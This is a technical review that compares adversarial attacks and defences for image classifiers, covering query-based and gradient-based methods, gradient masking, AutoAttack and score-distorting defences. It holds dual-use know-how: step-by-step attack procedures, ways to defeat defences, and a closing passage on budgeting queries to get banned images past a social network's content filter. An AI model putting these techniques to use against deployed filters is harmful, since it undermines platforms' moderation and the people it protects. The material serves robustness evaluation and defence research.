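For VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, Wicker and colleagues published four examples.

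| Original | New class | Confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great white shark | tiger shark | 42% | 113 |
| crutch | bakery | not given | 143 |
| ice lolly | nipple | 30% | 241 |
| pinwheel | radio telescope | 21% | 287 |

The changes cover 0.2% to 0.6% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L0 attack changed an average of only 48 entries on Inception v3, which takes larger images. Although the networks differ, the gap suggests that the VGG16 perturbations were well above the minimum. Four examples are also too few to establish an average. In the same paper as the VGG16 examples, the MNIST digits shown needed two to six changed pixels, but the mean over the test images was 14.1.

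The printed-photograph test was a response to Lu and colleagues, who had argued in 2017 that adversarial examples pose little threat to self-driving cars because they stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford and altered the pictures to fool YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. They printed one altered picture and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, television screens or microwaves, and one as a pizza. It still recognised the traffic lights in the unaltered pictures, so printing alone doesn't explain the errors.

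One such picture refutes the claim that adversarial examples never survive a change of viewpoint, but it doesn't show that they usually survive. Wicker and colleagues credit SIFT for the result, because it finds the same keypoints when an object is larger or rotated. But finding the same keypoints doesn't mean the network will respond to the altered pixels in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the attack turned pixels fully white, and a camera can pick up a white dot on a print much more easily than a faint change of colour. The same number of white pixels placed without SIFT might have survived equally well.

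### Fewer dimensions, or better ones?

An attack that concentrates on salient pixels might benefit from having fewer dimensions to search, and those dimensions may also have more influence on the prediction. Only the second benefit depends on saliency, since selecting pixels at random would also shrink the search.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the size of the search space. They split an MNIST digit into ten groups of pixels and allowed changes first in two groups and eventually in all ten. With the number of search rounds fixed, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the safe radius grew as they added groups. A smaller search space therefore makes the search easier, apart from any effect of which pixels it contains.

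They also found signs that the choice of pixels matters. In a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, changing one dimension was enough to fool the network in each of the three most sensitive groups, but the less sensitive groups were harder to attack. The most difficult adversarial example after three rounds of tree search was in the ninth group, at an L2 distance of 1.75. In a picture of a speed limit sign, changing one pixel was enough in each of the five most sensitive groups, while at least one other group contained no adversarial example within the permitted distance. But these are only two images, and the sensitivity came from the target network itself. Weights from SIFT or a surrogate may be much less accurate.

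Wang and colleagues tested a surrogate's attention map more directly. They ran their evolutionary attack twice on one randomly chosen photograph, once on the whole image and once on only the pixels the map marked as relevant. After both 5 and 200 generations, the perturbation looked less noisy with the map. They judged this by eye and reported no distances or query counts.

Even with figures for many images, their test would not have separated the benefit of targeting particular regions from the benefit of searching fewer dimensions, because the map did both. Comparing the map with a random mask of the same size would separate them. They mention that the attack's performance depended little on the choice of surrogate, which could mean that different networks attend to the same regions, or that the exact region matters little.

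The attack's main results don't isolate the effect of the map either. It used 10,000 queries per image (a population of 50 over 200 generations), and ResNet-101 and Inception v3 misclassified every image, at mean L2 distances of about 4. An earlier evolutionary attack that perturbed the whole image left 7% and 17% of 30 images correctly classified, but it also used a different optimiser.

The comparisons with other black-box attacks are hard to trust. In the comparison table, ZOO needed over 220,000 queries for mean L2 distances of 4.8 and 7.5, whereas its designers had reported 1.20 on ImageNet. The table also lists a mean L2 distance of 0.036 for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-101, with 30% of the images still correctly classified, even though that attack keeps the image misclassified at every step.

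### Saliency with access to the gradient

Class activation maps such as the one Wang and colleagues used are coarse. In a ResNet that takes 224 by 224 images, the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and software fills in the values in between. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, produced sharper maps in a white-box setting:

1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
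2. At each size, record the last layer's activations and the slopes of the predicted class's score with respect to them. Skip any size at which the prediction changes.
3. Resize both to the original image's dimensions and average them over the sizes.
4. Multiply the averages position by position, add up the products over the layer's channels and keep the positive values.

Enlarging the image gives the last layer a finer grid, so the average contains detail that a single 7 by 7 grid can't. Jalwana and colleagues used these maps to focus PGD on salient regions, which they say drastically reduced the size of the perturbation.

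PGD under an L∞ limit normally changes almost every dimension by a similar amount. If an attacker keeps the same limit but changes only a quarter of the dimensions, the L2 distance falls by about half, whichever quarter they choose. A smaller norm alone therefore does not show that the map identifies the right pixels. Testing that requires comparing PGD's success rate on the salient quarter with its success rate on a random quarter. An attack that minimises L2 or L0 directly has less need of a map, since it already uses the gradient to decide which pixels to change.

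### Salient patches as a starting point

Saliency seems to have helped more in a label-only attack. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) used it to choose what to paste into the image rather than which of the image's own pixels to change.

A targeted Boundary Attack normally starts from a complete photograph of the target class. To get a picture of a water bottle classified as a lion, for example, the attacker starts from a photograph of a lion, which is far from the original picture. Diehl and colleagues used a surrogate model's saliency map to cut out only the important part of the lion, such as its face. They made 50 candidates by pasting such patches into the water-bottle picture at random positions and sizes, then tried them on the target network in order of distance from the original, and one of the first ten usually worked.

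They tested this against Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with randomly chosen target classes. An attack counted as successful once the L2 distance was below 25.89. The percentages below are success rates after the given number of queries, including those used to find a starting image.

| Starting image | 500 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
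| closest photograph of the target class | 4% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| salient patches | 29% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| salient patches, with tuned settings | 32% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing only the starting image reduced the median by 72%. A patch leaves most of the original picture intact, so the attack starts much closer to it and can concentrate on the area where the two images differ. Both advantages would apply to any small patch that the network classifies as a lion. Diehl and colleagues did not try patches chosen without saliency, such as the centre of each lion photograph. The saliency map probably helps, since a patch of grass from the same photograph is unlikely to be classified as a lion, but a simple crop might do nearly as well.

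The distance limit is also generous, at more than six times SimBA's mean L2 distance on ImageNet. Some pasted images were within it before the attack changed them further. Diehl and colleagues themselves argue that an image in which a person can see both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, so part of the speed-up may come from images that aren't adversarial by that standard.

### Shapes placed without a map

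Other black-box attacks do well without a saliency map. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1% or 2% of a photograph with thin rectangles that look like scratches. In the 1% version of the untargeted attack, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide.

1. Draw 25 strokes with random positions and angles, and submit a copy of the image with each one.
2. Keep the stroke that leaves the lowest confidence in the original class.
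3. Repeat until the strokes cover the chosen share of the image.
4. After that, take out one stroke at a time, try 25 replacements, and accept a replacement if it lowers the confidence further.

Gupta and colleagues compared feature-guided search with two other attacks that change a small area. Patch-RS, the patch version of the random-search method Sparse-RS (Croce and colleagues, 2022), changes a single connected patch. IMPACT (2025) uses an evolutionary search to find irregular patches in several pieces. The table gives success rates and mean queries for untargeted attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, limited to 1% of the image area and 10,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 10,000 queries.

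| Network | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8%, 1,469 | 90.0%, 1,518 | 88.2%, 1,990 |
| VGG-16 | 100%, 231 | 94.6%, 1,310 | 92.4%, 1,562 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8%, 1,106 | 88.4%, 1,652 | 86.2%, 2,175 |

STROKE has the best figures in every row, but the comparison slightly favours it. It stops adding strokes when average coverage over a batch of images reaches 1%, so strokes can cover more than 1% of an individual image. Failures also strongly affect the means. Judging by the figures, successful attacks on ResNet-50 took about 810 queries with STROKE and 580 with IMPACT, although STROKE succeeded on a few more images.

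In targeted attacks with 2% of the image area, STROKE made VGG-16 predict the chosen class for 80.0% of images, compared with 35.4% for IMPACT and 30.8% for Patch-RS. On ResNet-50, IMPACT did best at 57.8%, followed by STROKE at 43.0% and Patch-RS at 20.0%.

The VGG-16 result allows a rough comparison with feature-guided search. At 25 queries per stroke, 231 queries are enough for nine or ten strokes, which cover around 220 to 240 pixels. The four VGG16 examples from Wicker and colleagues changed between 113 and 287 pixels. STROKE changed about as many, although it drew positions uniformly over the image and did not search for the smallest change. The images and trained weights may differ, so the evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that keypoints give a large advantage.

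Position still matters in STROKE, which finds good positions by querying the target model. The best of 25 random strokes is, on average, in the top 4% (1/26) of all possible strokes at that point in the attack. A saliency map would be worthwhile only if it saved some of those 25 queries. If it doubled the share of random strokes that land in a good position, the attacker would need to try about half as many.

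Doubling may be near the upper end of what to expect. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search changed the most salient pixels about 2.3 times as often as chance would predict, but that saliency was computed from the target's gradient, and SIFT doesn't use the target at all. The estimate is crude because the pixels changed by one search are not the only useful ones.

### The missing control

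None of these experiments runs the same attack with and without saliency on many images while keeping everything else fixed, including the number of dimensions searched. For feature-guided search, the obvious control is to replace the SIFT weights with uniform ones. Wicker and colleagues claim that the search would also work from random weights, only more slowly, but they publish no test of this. Readers need to know the size of that slowdown to judge the value of the features.

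A control with uniform weights would not be enough, because SIFT weights also concentrate the changes in small clusters. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so clustering could help wherever the clusters are. A second control could use the keypoints of another, randomly chosen image, which would keep the clusters but place them without regard to the picture. A third could keep the correct keypoints and replace the tree search with independent random plays, to measure how much the game itself contributes.

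| Version | Weights | Search | What a comparison with the original measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the image's own keypoints | tree | – |
| Uniform | equal for all pixels | tree | the total effect of SIFT |
| Borrowed | another image's keypoints | tree | the effect of matching the picture |
| No tree | the image's own keypoints | independent random plays | the effect of the game search |

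Each version should get the same query budget, and the results should include both the number of changed pixels and the success rate.

Even in 2018, the experiment would have taken less than two days on one machine. At the speeds that Wu and colleagues measured for SafeCV, each of the four versions would take about 11 hours to run on 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The number of changed pixels varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 18 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10, but 1,000 images per version would be enough to detect a difference of about two pixels on MNIST or one on CIFAR-10.

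An even simpler test would be to run STROKE on current networks with the centres of the strokes drawn from the SIFT mixture instead of uniformly, leaving the rest of the code unchanged.

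## How do query-based and gradient-based attacks compare on equal terms?

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same classifier, images, distance measure, distance limit, budget, and goal (untargeted or targeted). Both should also use the same loss, unless the loss is part of what is being tested.

The choice of loss affects the strength of a gradient-based attack more than one might expect. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD and their own variant, APGD, on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. They tried three losses: cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, and their new difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

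| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers the average by more than four points, compared with one or two for replacing PGD with APGD. Black-box attacks are at least as sensitive to the choice of loss. On a ResNet-50, with a limit of 15,000 iterations, Tariolle and Yger got a success rate of 85.0% from Square Attack with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. If a paper runs Square Attack with its usual margin loss and PGD with cross-entropy, some of the difference in their results comes from the losses.

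Testing an attack on more images gives a more precise success rate. A success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 images and 1 point with 1,000. To check whether 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, are enough, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) drew five such sets at random for *BlackboxBench*, their benchmark of black-box attacks. The attacks' success rates, query counts and ranking barely changed from one set to the next. Results varied a great deal between individual images, even within a class, so a handful of images isn't enough.

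The attacks should also be compared on images of the same size. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks with an L∞ limit succeed less often on smaller versions of the ImageNet photographs. The linear argument from Goodfellow and colleagues predicts this, because a smaller image has fewer dimensions over which changes of size ε can add up.

Attack budgets must also be measured in the same unit to be equal. Tariolle and Yger allowed SimBA and Square Attack 10,000 iterations each, but an iteration of SimBA takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, while one of Square Attack takes exactly one. SimBA was therefore allowed more queries, but it still lost the comparison.

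### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 images with a mean of 500 queries, and attack B succeeds on 60 with a mean of 200. If the means cover only the successes, B looks cheaper. Now set the budget at 10,000 queries and charge every failure the full amount:

- A averages 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,450 queries per image.
- B averages 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,120 queries per image.

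Counting the full query budget for each failed image is a convention, and the ranking can depend on it. If all the successes came within 1,000 queries and the budget were 1,000, A would average 550 queries per image and B 520. An attacker who knew that B never succeeds after 400 queries could stop it there and use an average of only 280. Plotting success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem because readers can compare the attacks at the budget they care about.

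The same reversal occurs in published results. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) compares its method with the wave version of SimBA in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The last column below is calculated from the reported failure rates and means.

| Attack | Failed | Mean, own successes | Mean, images all attacks solved | Mean, failures charged 10,000 |
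|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,732 |
| SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |

SimBA's mean query count over its own successes is lower than Square Attack's because SimBA failed on many of the images where Square Attack needed the most queries. On the images that Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all solved, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA. The last column may make SimBA look worse than it is, because SimBA can run out of directions to try before it uses up its query budget.

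Medians have the same weakness. When Tariolle and Yger added their wrapper to Square Attack with cross-entropy, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 85.0% to 98.0%, but the median among successes also rose, from 335 iterations to 756. The median rose because the attack now solved difficult images that had previously counted as failures, not because it had become slower.

Zheng and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only, then divide this mean by the success rate to rank classifiers by how hard they are to attack. This gives 556 for A and 333 for B, so B still appears to need fewer queries, but the division doesn't add the queries spent on failures. If each failure uses the full budget of 10,000 queries, A needs about 1,611 queries per adversarial example and B needs about 6,867.

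### Success rates on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

By 2020, query-based and gradient-based attacks both succeeded almost every time on undefended networks, so comparing their success rates requires harder targets. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues' query-based attack failed on 0.3% of images on Inception v3 and on none on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Half of its successes on ResNet-50 took 11 queries or fewer.

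Adversarial training provides them: designers attack the network with PGD during training and teach it to classify the resulting images correctly. Two MNIST networks trained this way had become standard test cases, and many researchers had tried to lower their robust accuracy, mostly with white-box attacks and without a limit on computation. The table compares Square Attack with the best result published at the time, at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

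| Network | Best earlier result | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 93.33% | 92.58% |

Square Attack was about 12 images in 10,000 behind on the first network and 75 ahead on the second. These are strong results for a method that can't compute a gradient, but they took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, so an image on which every run failed could take a million queries. A tester can run that many on their own machine, but it would be expensive on a paid service.

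Other black-box attacks did less well. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient from queries, left the first network with a robust accuracy of 91.47%. A tester therefore can't assume that all black-box attacks are strong because one is.

### When the gradient is no use

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits the defences' designers had set.

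A simple case is a defence that rounds every channel to the nearest tenth before the network sees the image. Channels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. But raising the channel to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, which may well change the label. Athalye and colleagues get around such defences by rounding the image as usual on the forward pass, then computing the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps.

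Randomness in the defence can also make the gradient unreliable, and so can a very long chain of computations that makes it vanish or explode. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws.

Masking can even arise from the scale of the logits. Suppose a two-class network's correct logit leads by 10. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and this factor is about 0.000045. Multiplying all the logits by 20 leaves every image's label unchanged, but it raises the lead to 200 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

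Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. The DLR loss avoids the problem because it divides one difference of logits by another, which cancels the scale. Black-box attacks can have a similar problem if the classifier returns probabilities already rounded to 1 and 0, because small changes to the image then don't change the scores.

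### Why a black-box win is a warning

A white-box attacker can always ignore the parameters and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack succeeds at least as often as the best black-box attack. If Square Attack fools a network on many images where PGD fails, PGD has missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a sign of masked gradients, along with a single-step attack that beats an iterative one and an attack that can't reach 100% success even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

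Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks. They tested it under L2, where researchers already knew that PGD suffered from masking. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | L2 limit 2.0 | L2 limit 2.5 | L2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 random start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
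| PGD, 10 random starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

At a limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 starts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while Square Attack brought it down to 2.4%. A tester who relied on PGD would have wrongly counted at least a third of the test images as safe. Robust accuracy under PGD also kept falling sharply as the number of starts grew, so most runs were evidently getting stuck.

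The last two rows show that the absence of this sign doesn't rule out a problem. SimBA and SignHunter did worse than a single run of PGD, so a tester who had tried only those two would have seen nothing suspicious. SignHunter was at a particular disadvantage because it considers only perturbations that change every dimension by the same amount, which suits L∞ much better than L2.

A small black-box lead is weaker evidence of gradient masking. Square Attack's 0.75-point lead on the TRADES network could simply reflect its million queries. Athalye and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training doesn't mask gradients, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 under L∞, the distance used in training. The MNIST case shows that this conclusion doesn't hold for every dataset and distance.

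Gradient masking sometimes only increases the computation a gradient-based attack needs. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that penalise certain patterns of logits during training. On MNIST, PGD with one start left them with robust accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%, while 10,000 starts reduced these to 4.1% and 5.0%. Square Attack reached 6.1% and 2.6% in one run of at most 20,000 queries. Against logit squeezing on CIFAR-10, Square Attack left 7.2% and PGD with 100 starts left 1.7%, so the gradient still helped there.

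The opposite error can also occur when a defence alters the returned scores, as the one from Javeri and colleagues does, because this can hinder score-based attacks while leaving the network as vulnerable as before.

### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to choose attacks and settings for every new defence. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

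| Attack | What it does | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss for the correct class | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest change towards each of nine classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random squares without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The first three attacks all depend on gradients, so a defence that masks gradients can defeat all three. Square Attack is included because it does not use gradients. APGD is included in two versions because the DLR loss still works when large logits have flattened the cross-entropy loss.

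In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version that needed slightly more computation. For 13 classifiers, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than reported. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in that evaluation. Croce and Hein rightly describe the ensemble as a minimum test for a new defence, since a classifier that withstands its four attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

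### What the newer benchmarks add

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers 29 query-based attacks published between 2017 and 2023. Of these, 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. The best attacks in both groups also use a surrogate model. MCG leads the score-based attacks, with PRGF close behind, and CISA leads the label-only ones. Square Attack is the best of the random-search methods that don't use a surrogate.

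The size of the lead depends on the distance limit. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images, and the older Parsimonious Attack on 27%. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. MCG and Square Attack therefore have the same success rate, to the nearest percentage point, at both of these limits, although Zheng and colleagues say that attacks with a surrogate do better at every limit. The surrogate can raise the success rate only at the limits in between, though it may save queries at any limit.

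The benchmark also shows that a network can be harder to attack with queries without being robust. Most black-box attacks needed more queries per success against ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two fairly modern networks, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. But when Zheng and colleagues attacked networks from the same families using the networks' own gradients, none withstood the attacks, and the newer designs were no safer than the older ones.

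By contrast, the attacks succeeded much less often on two adversarially trained ResNets than on an ordinary ResNet-50, but the successful ones took about as many queries. Tariolle and Yger's results on an adversarially trained network suggest why. For all but nine or ten of 50 images, the attack either succeeded almost at once or never did. The mean number of queries over successful attacks would therefore miss most of the benefit of adversarial training, and a larger query budget would barely raise the success rate.

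Zheng and colleagues plotted the paths that PGD and NES took from the same images to explain why PGD succeeds where NES fails or needs far more queries. The NES paths were smooth, while the PGD paths looped and crossed near the decision boundary. The researchers attribute the difference to PGD's exact gradient. This reason is sound, but the plots add little support because they were made with t-SNE, which reduces the image space to two dimensions and doesn't reliably preserve distances.

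RobustBench is the main public ranking of defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy from any attack. Neither figure compares query-based with gradient-based attacks, since AutoAttack's result combines three gradient-based attacks with one black-box attack.

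In a small direct comparison in 2026, Krone and colleagues tested RIBA and PGD on 100 images, allowing 10,000 queries or gradient steps per image. The target was a WideResNet-82-8, an adversarially trained network near the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. RIBA and PGD each fooled the network on 18 images, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, fooled it on 13.

With 100 images, a measured rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 27%, so the tie is only approximate. Krone and colleagues also don't report whether PGD and RIBA succeeded on the same images. If they succeeded on different ones, each attack missed adversarial examples that the other found. AutoAttack would have been a stronger white-box baseline than PGD alone. Still, this result and the 2019 MNIST results both show that a good black-box attack with a large budget can come close to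 a gradient-based one on an adversarially trained network.

### Which attacks find smaller perturbations?

An attack can succeed more often and still return larger perturbations. Square Attack, for instance, goes straight to the permitted limit.

ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack allow the cleanest comparison of perturbation size, because ZOO uses nearly the same loss but estimates the gradient from queries. In mean L2 distance, ZOO's perturbations were only slightly larger than the white-box attack's on CIFAR-10, but more than three times as large on ImageNet. Access to the gradient therefore clearly helps find small perturbations on large images, at least on undefended networks.

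Masking can reverse this. The results on the MNIST network at three L2 limits roughly show the distance at which each attack succeeds on half of the images. That distance is below 2.0 for Square Attack, between 2.0 and 2.5 for PGD with 100 starts, and above 3.0 for PGD with one start. Square Attack found closer adversarial examples even though it doesn't try to shrink its perturbations.

Label-only attacks shrink their perturbations, so Zheng and colleagues plot mean squared error, the average squared change per dimension, against the number of queries. CISA's error falls fastest in the early stages. Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate model, still produces large perturbations after many queries. A label-only attack's perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries it used.

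### What a query costs

A query and a gradient step both send an image through the network once. The gradient step also needs a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass. On the tester's own machine, a gradient step therefore takes roughly as long as three queries.

A query to an ImageNet classifier returns at most a thousand scores, while a backward pass through Inception v3 returns 268,203 partial derivatives, one for each input value. Giving PGD 10,000 steps and a black-box attack 10,000 queries therefore equalises the number of forward passes, but PGD still receives far more information.

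In AutoAttack, a step of Square Attack takes less compute than a step of APGD, but Square Attack can use more compute in total. For an image on which every attack fails, the two versions of APGD take 1,000 steps in total, equivalent to about 3,000 forward passes, while Square Attack takes 5,000 forward passes.

When attacking a closed service, the price of queries matters more than computing time. Against the adversarially trained network, RIBA's 18 successes took a mean of 1,117 queries, but each of its 82 failures used the full 10,000. The total is about 840,000 queries, or 46,700 for each adversarial example. At Clarifai's 2018 prices, each example would cost about $112.

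A smaller query budget would have made each adversarial example much cheaper. RIBA's median was 414 queries, so about nine of the 18 successes came within that number. Stopping every run there would have used at most 41,400 queries in total, or 4,600 per adversarial example, about $11. The attacker would get half as many adversarial examples for a twentieth of the money. A tester measuring the network's robustness should instead let the attack continue.

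Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the query savings reported for attacks that use a surrogate leave out the computation needed to train it, which is considerable for ImageNet. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids this training, while one who faces an unusual classifier trained on private data may not be able to build a good surrogate at all. MCG's lead over Square Attack in the benchmark therefore applies to attackers who already have a surrogate. Similarly, PGD's advantage is available only to someone who has the network's parameters, and that person has no need to limit queries.

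## What changes when the classifier's owner limits or disturbs its answers?

An attack's success rate at 10,000 queries predicts how it will do against a real service only if the service answers every query, answers accurately and penalises all queries equally. The service's owner can break these conditions by disturbing the scores, penalising some images more than others, capping the number of queries or refusing images that look like part of an attack.

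### Noisy answers

A score-based attack often has to compare two nearly equal scores. In the earlier SimBA example, changing one colour channel lowered the cat score from 0.700 to 0.698. If the owner adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.014, seven times the real change. SimBA then gets the direction of the change wrong 44% of the time.

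Larger steps are easier to judge. In the Square Attack example, one square lowered the margin from 0.50 to 0.47. The same amount of noise on the margin would make the attack misjudge that step less than 2% of the time.

If the owner draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can average it out, but would have to submit each image about 82 times to bring SimBA's error rate down to 10%.

Javeri and colleagues tested several noise defences against attacks limited to 1,000 queries per image. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each submitted image. Under L∞, this reduced the success rate of Bandits from 98% to 41%, but that of Square Attack only from 99% to 81%. The noise also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by about 1%. Adding noise to the logits lowered accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.8%.

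### Scores that mislead on purpose

Javeri and colleagues' own method, the gradient confusion defence (GCD), uses no randomness, so averaging doesn't help against it. It leaves the classifier alone and changes the probabilities on their way out:

1. Compute the class probabilities and the Jacobian of the logits.
2. Work out how the margin would have to respond to the logits for its apparent gradient to point as far as possible from the true one.
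3. Search for probabilities that come close to producing this response, with a limit of 0.5 on the total change across all classes. For ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.
4. Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If a different class now has the highest value, swap the two values so that the label stays the same.

Suppose a useful step lowers a photograph's true margin from 0.50 to 0.49. GCD might return a margin of 0.25 before the step and 0.30 after it. The attacker would conclude that the step had raised the margin and undo it.

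For very small random steps, the chance of misjudging a step is the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180°, so it reaches 50% at 90°. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle stayed around 25° to 28°, which corresponds to errors in about 15% of steps. But the proof subtracts a correction that grows with the step size and the number of dimensions, so it guarantees little for steps as large as Square Attack's.

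The table shows success rates on the ResNet-18, again with 1,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack is an L0 attack that searches for a small set of pixels to replace with values from a fixed synthetic image.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on logits | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Bandits, L∞ | 98.0% | 47.7% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 64.1% | 30.7% |
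| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 38.8% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack, L0 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 38.6% |

Under L∞, Square Attack's remaining successes took a mean of only 11 queries. Most must have come almost immediately, and the search rarely succeeded after that.

Javeri and colleagues also tested GCD on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. On the ViT-B/16, an older defence called AAA, which also deliberately reshapes the scores, did better than GCD in three of five tests. For example, Square Attack under L∞ succeeded on 26.7% of images with AAA and 33.8% with GCD.

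GCD does not reduce clean accuracy because it never changes the label, but it does alter the confidence values that some users rely on. On ImageNet, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other defences. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because of the rescaling. Computing an answer also takes about 15% longer.

The tests against adaptive attackers were weak. Javeri and colleagues combined Square Attack with two existing techniques, one that averages ten answers and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. The combined attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, respectively, on the ViT-B/16. Neither technique was designed to defeat GCD, and averaging ten identical answers only wastes queries. A proper test would use an attacker who knows how GCD works and tries to undo the distortion, for instance using a surrogate's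 Jacobian.

They tested no label-only attacks either. Since GCD always returns the original label, HopSkipJump would get the same answers with or without the defence.

### When some queries cost more than others

An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a content filter can be penalized more for queries the filter flags than for those it passes. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of the social network X, where an account can post up to 2,400 times a day but is suspended after about 5 to 10 violations. The filter flags roughly half the queries in an ordinary label-only attack, so with a limit of ten violations, the attacker would lose an account about every 20 posts.

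If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the total is

cost = c · (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries)

Ordinary attacks count flagged and unflagged queries equally (c = 1). Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier designed "stealthy" attacks that avoid flagged queries and don't count the others, which can also be wasteful. One of these attacks made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the unflagged ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit. On the same assumptions, one violation uses up as much of an account as 240 ordinary posts, so c is about 240.

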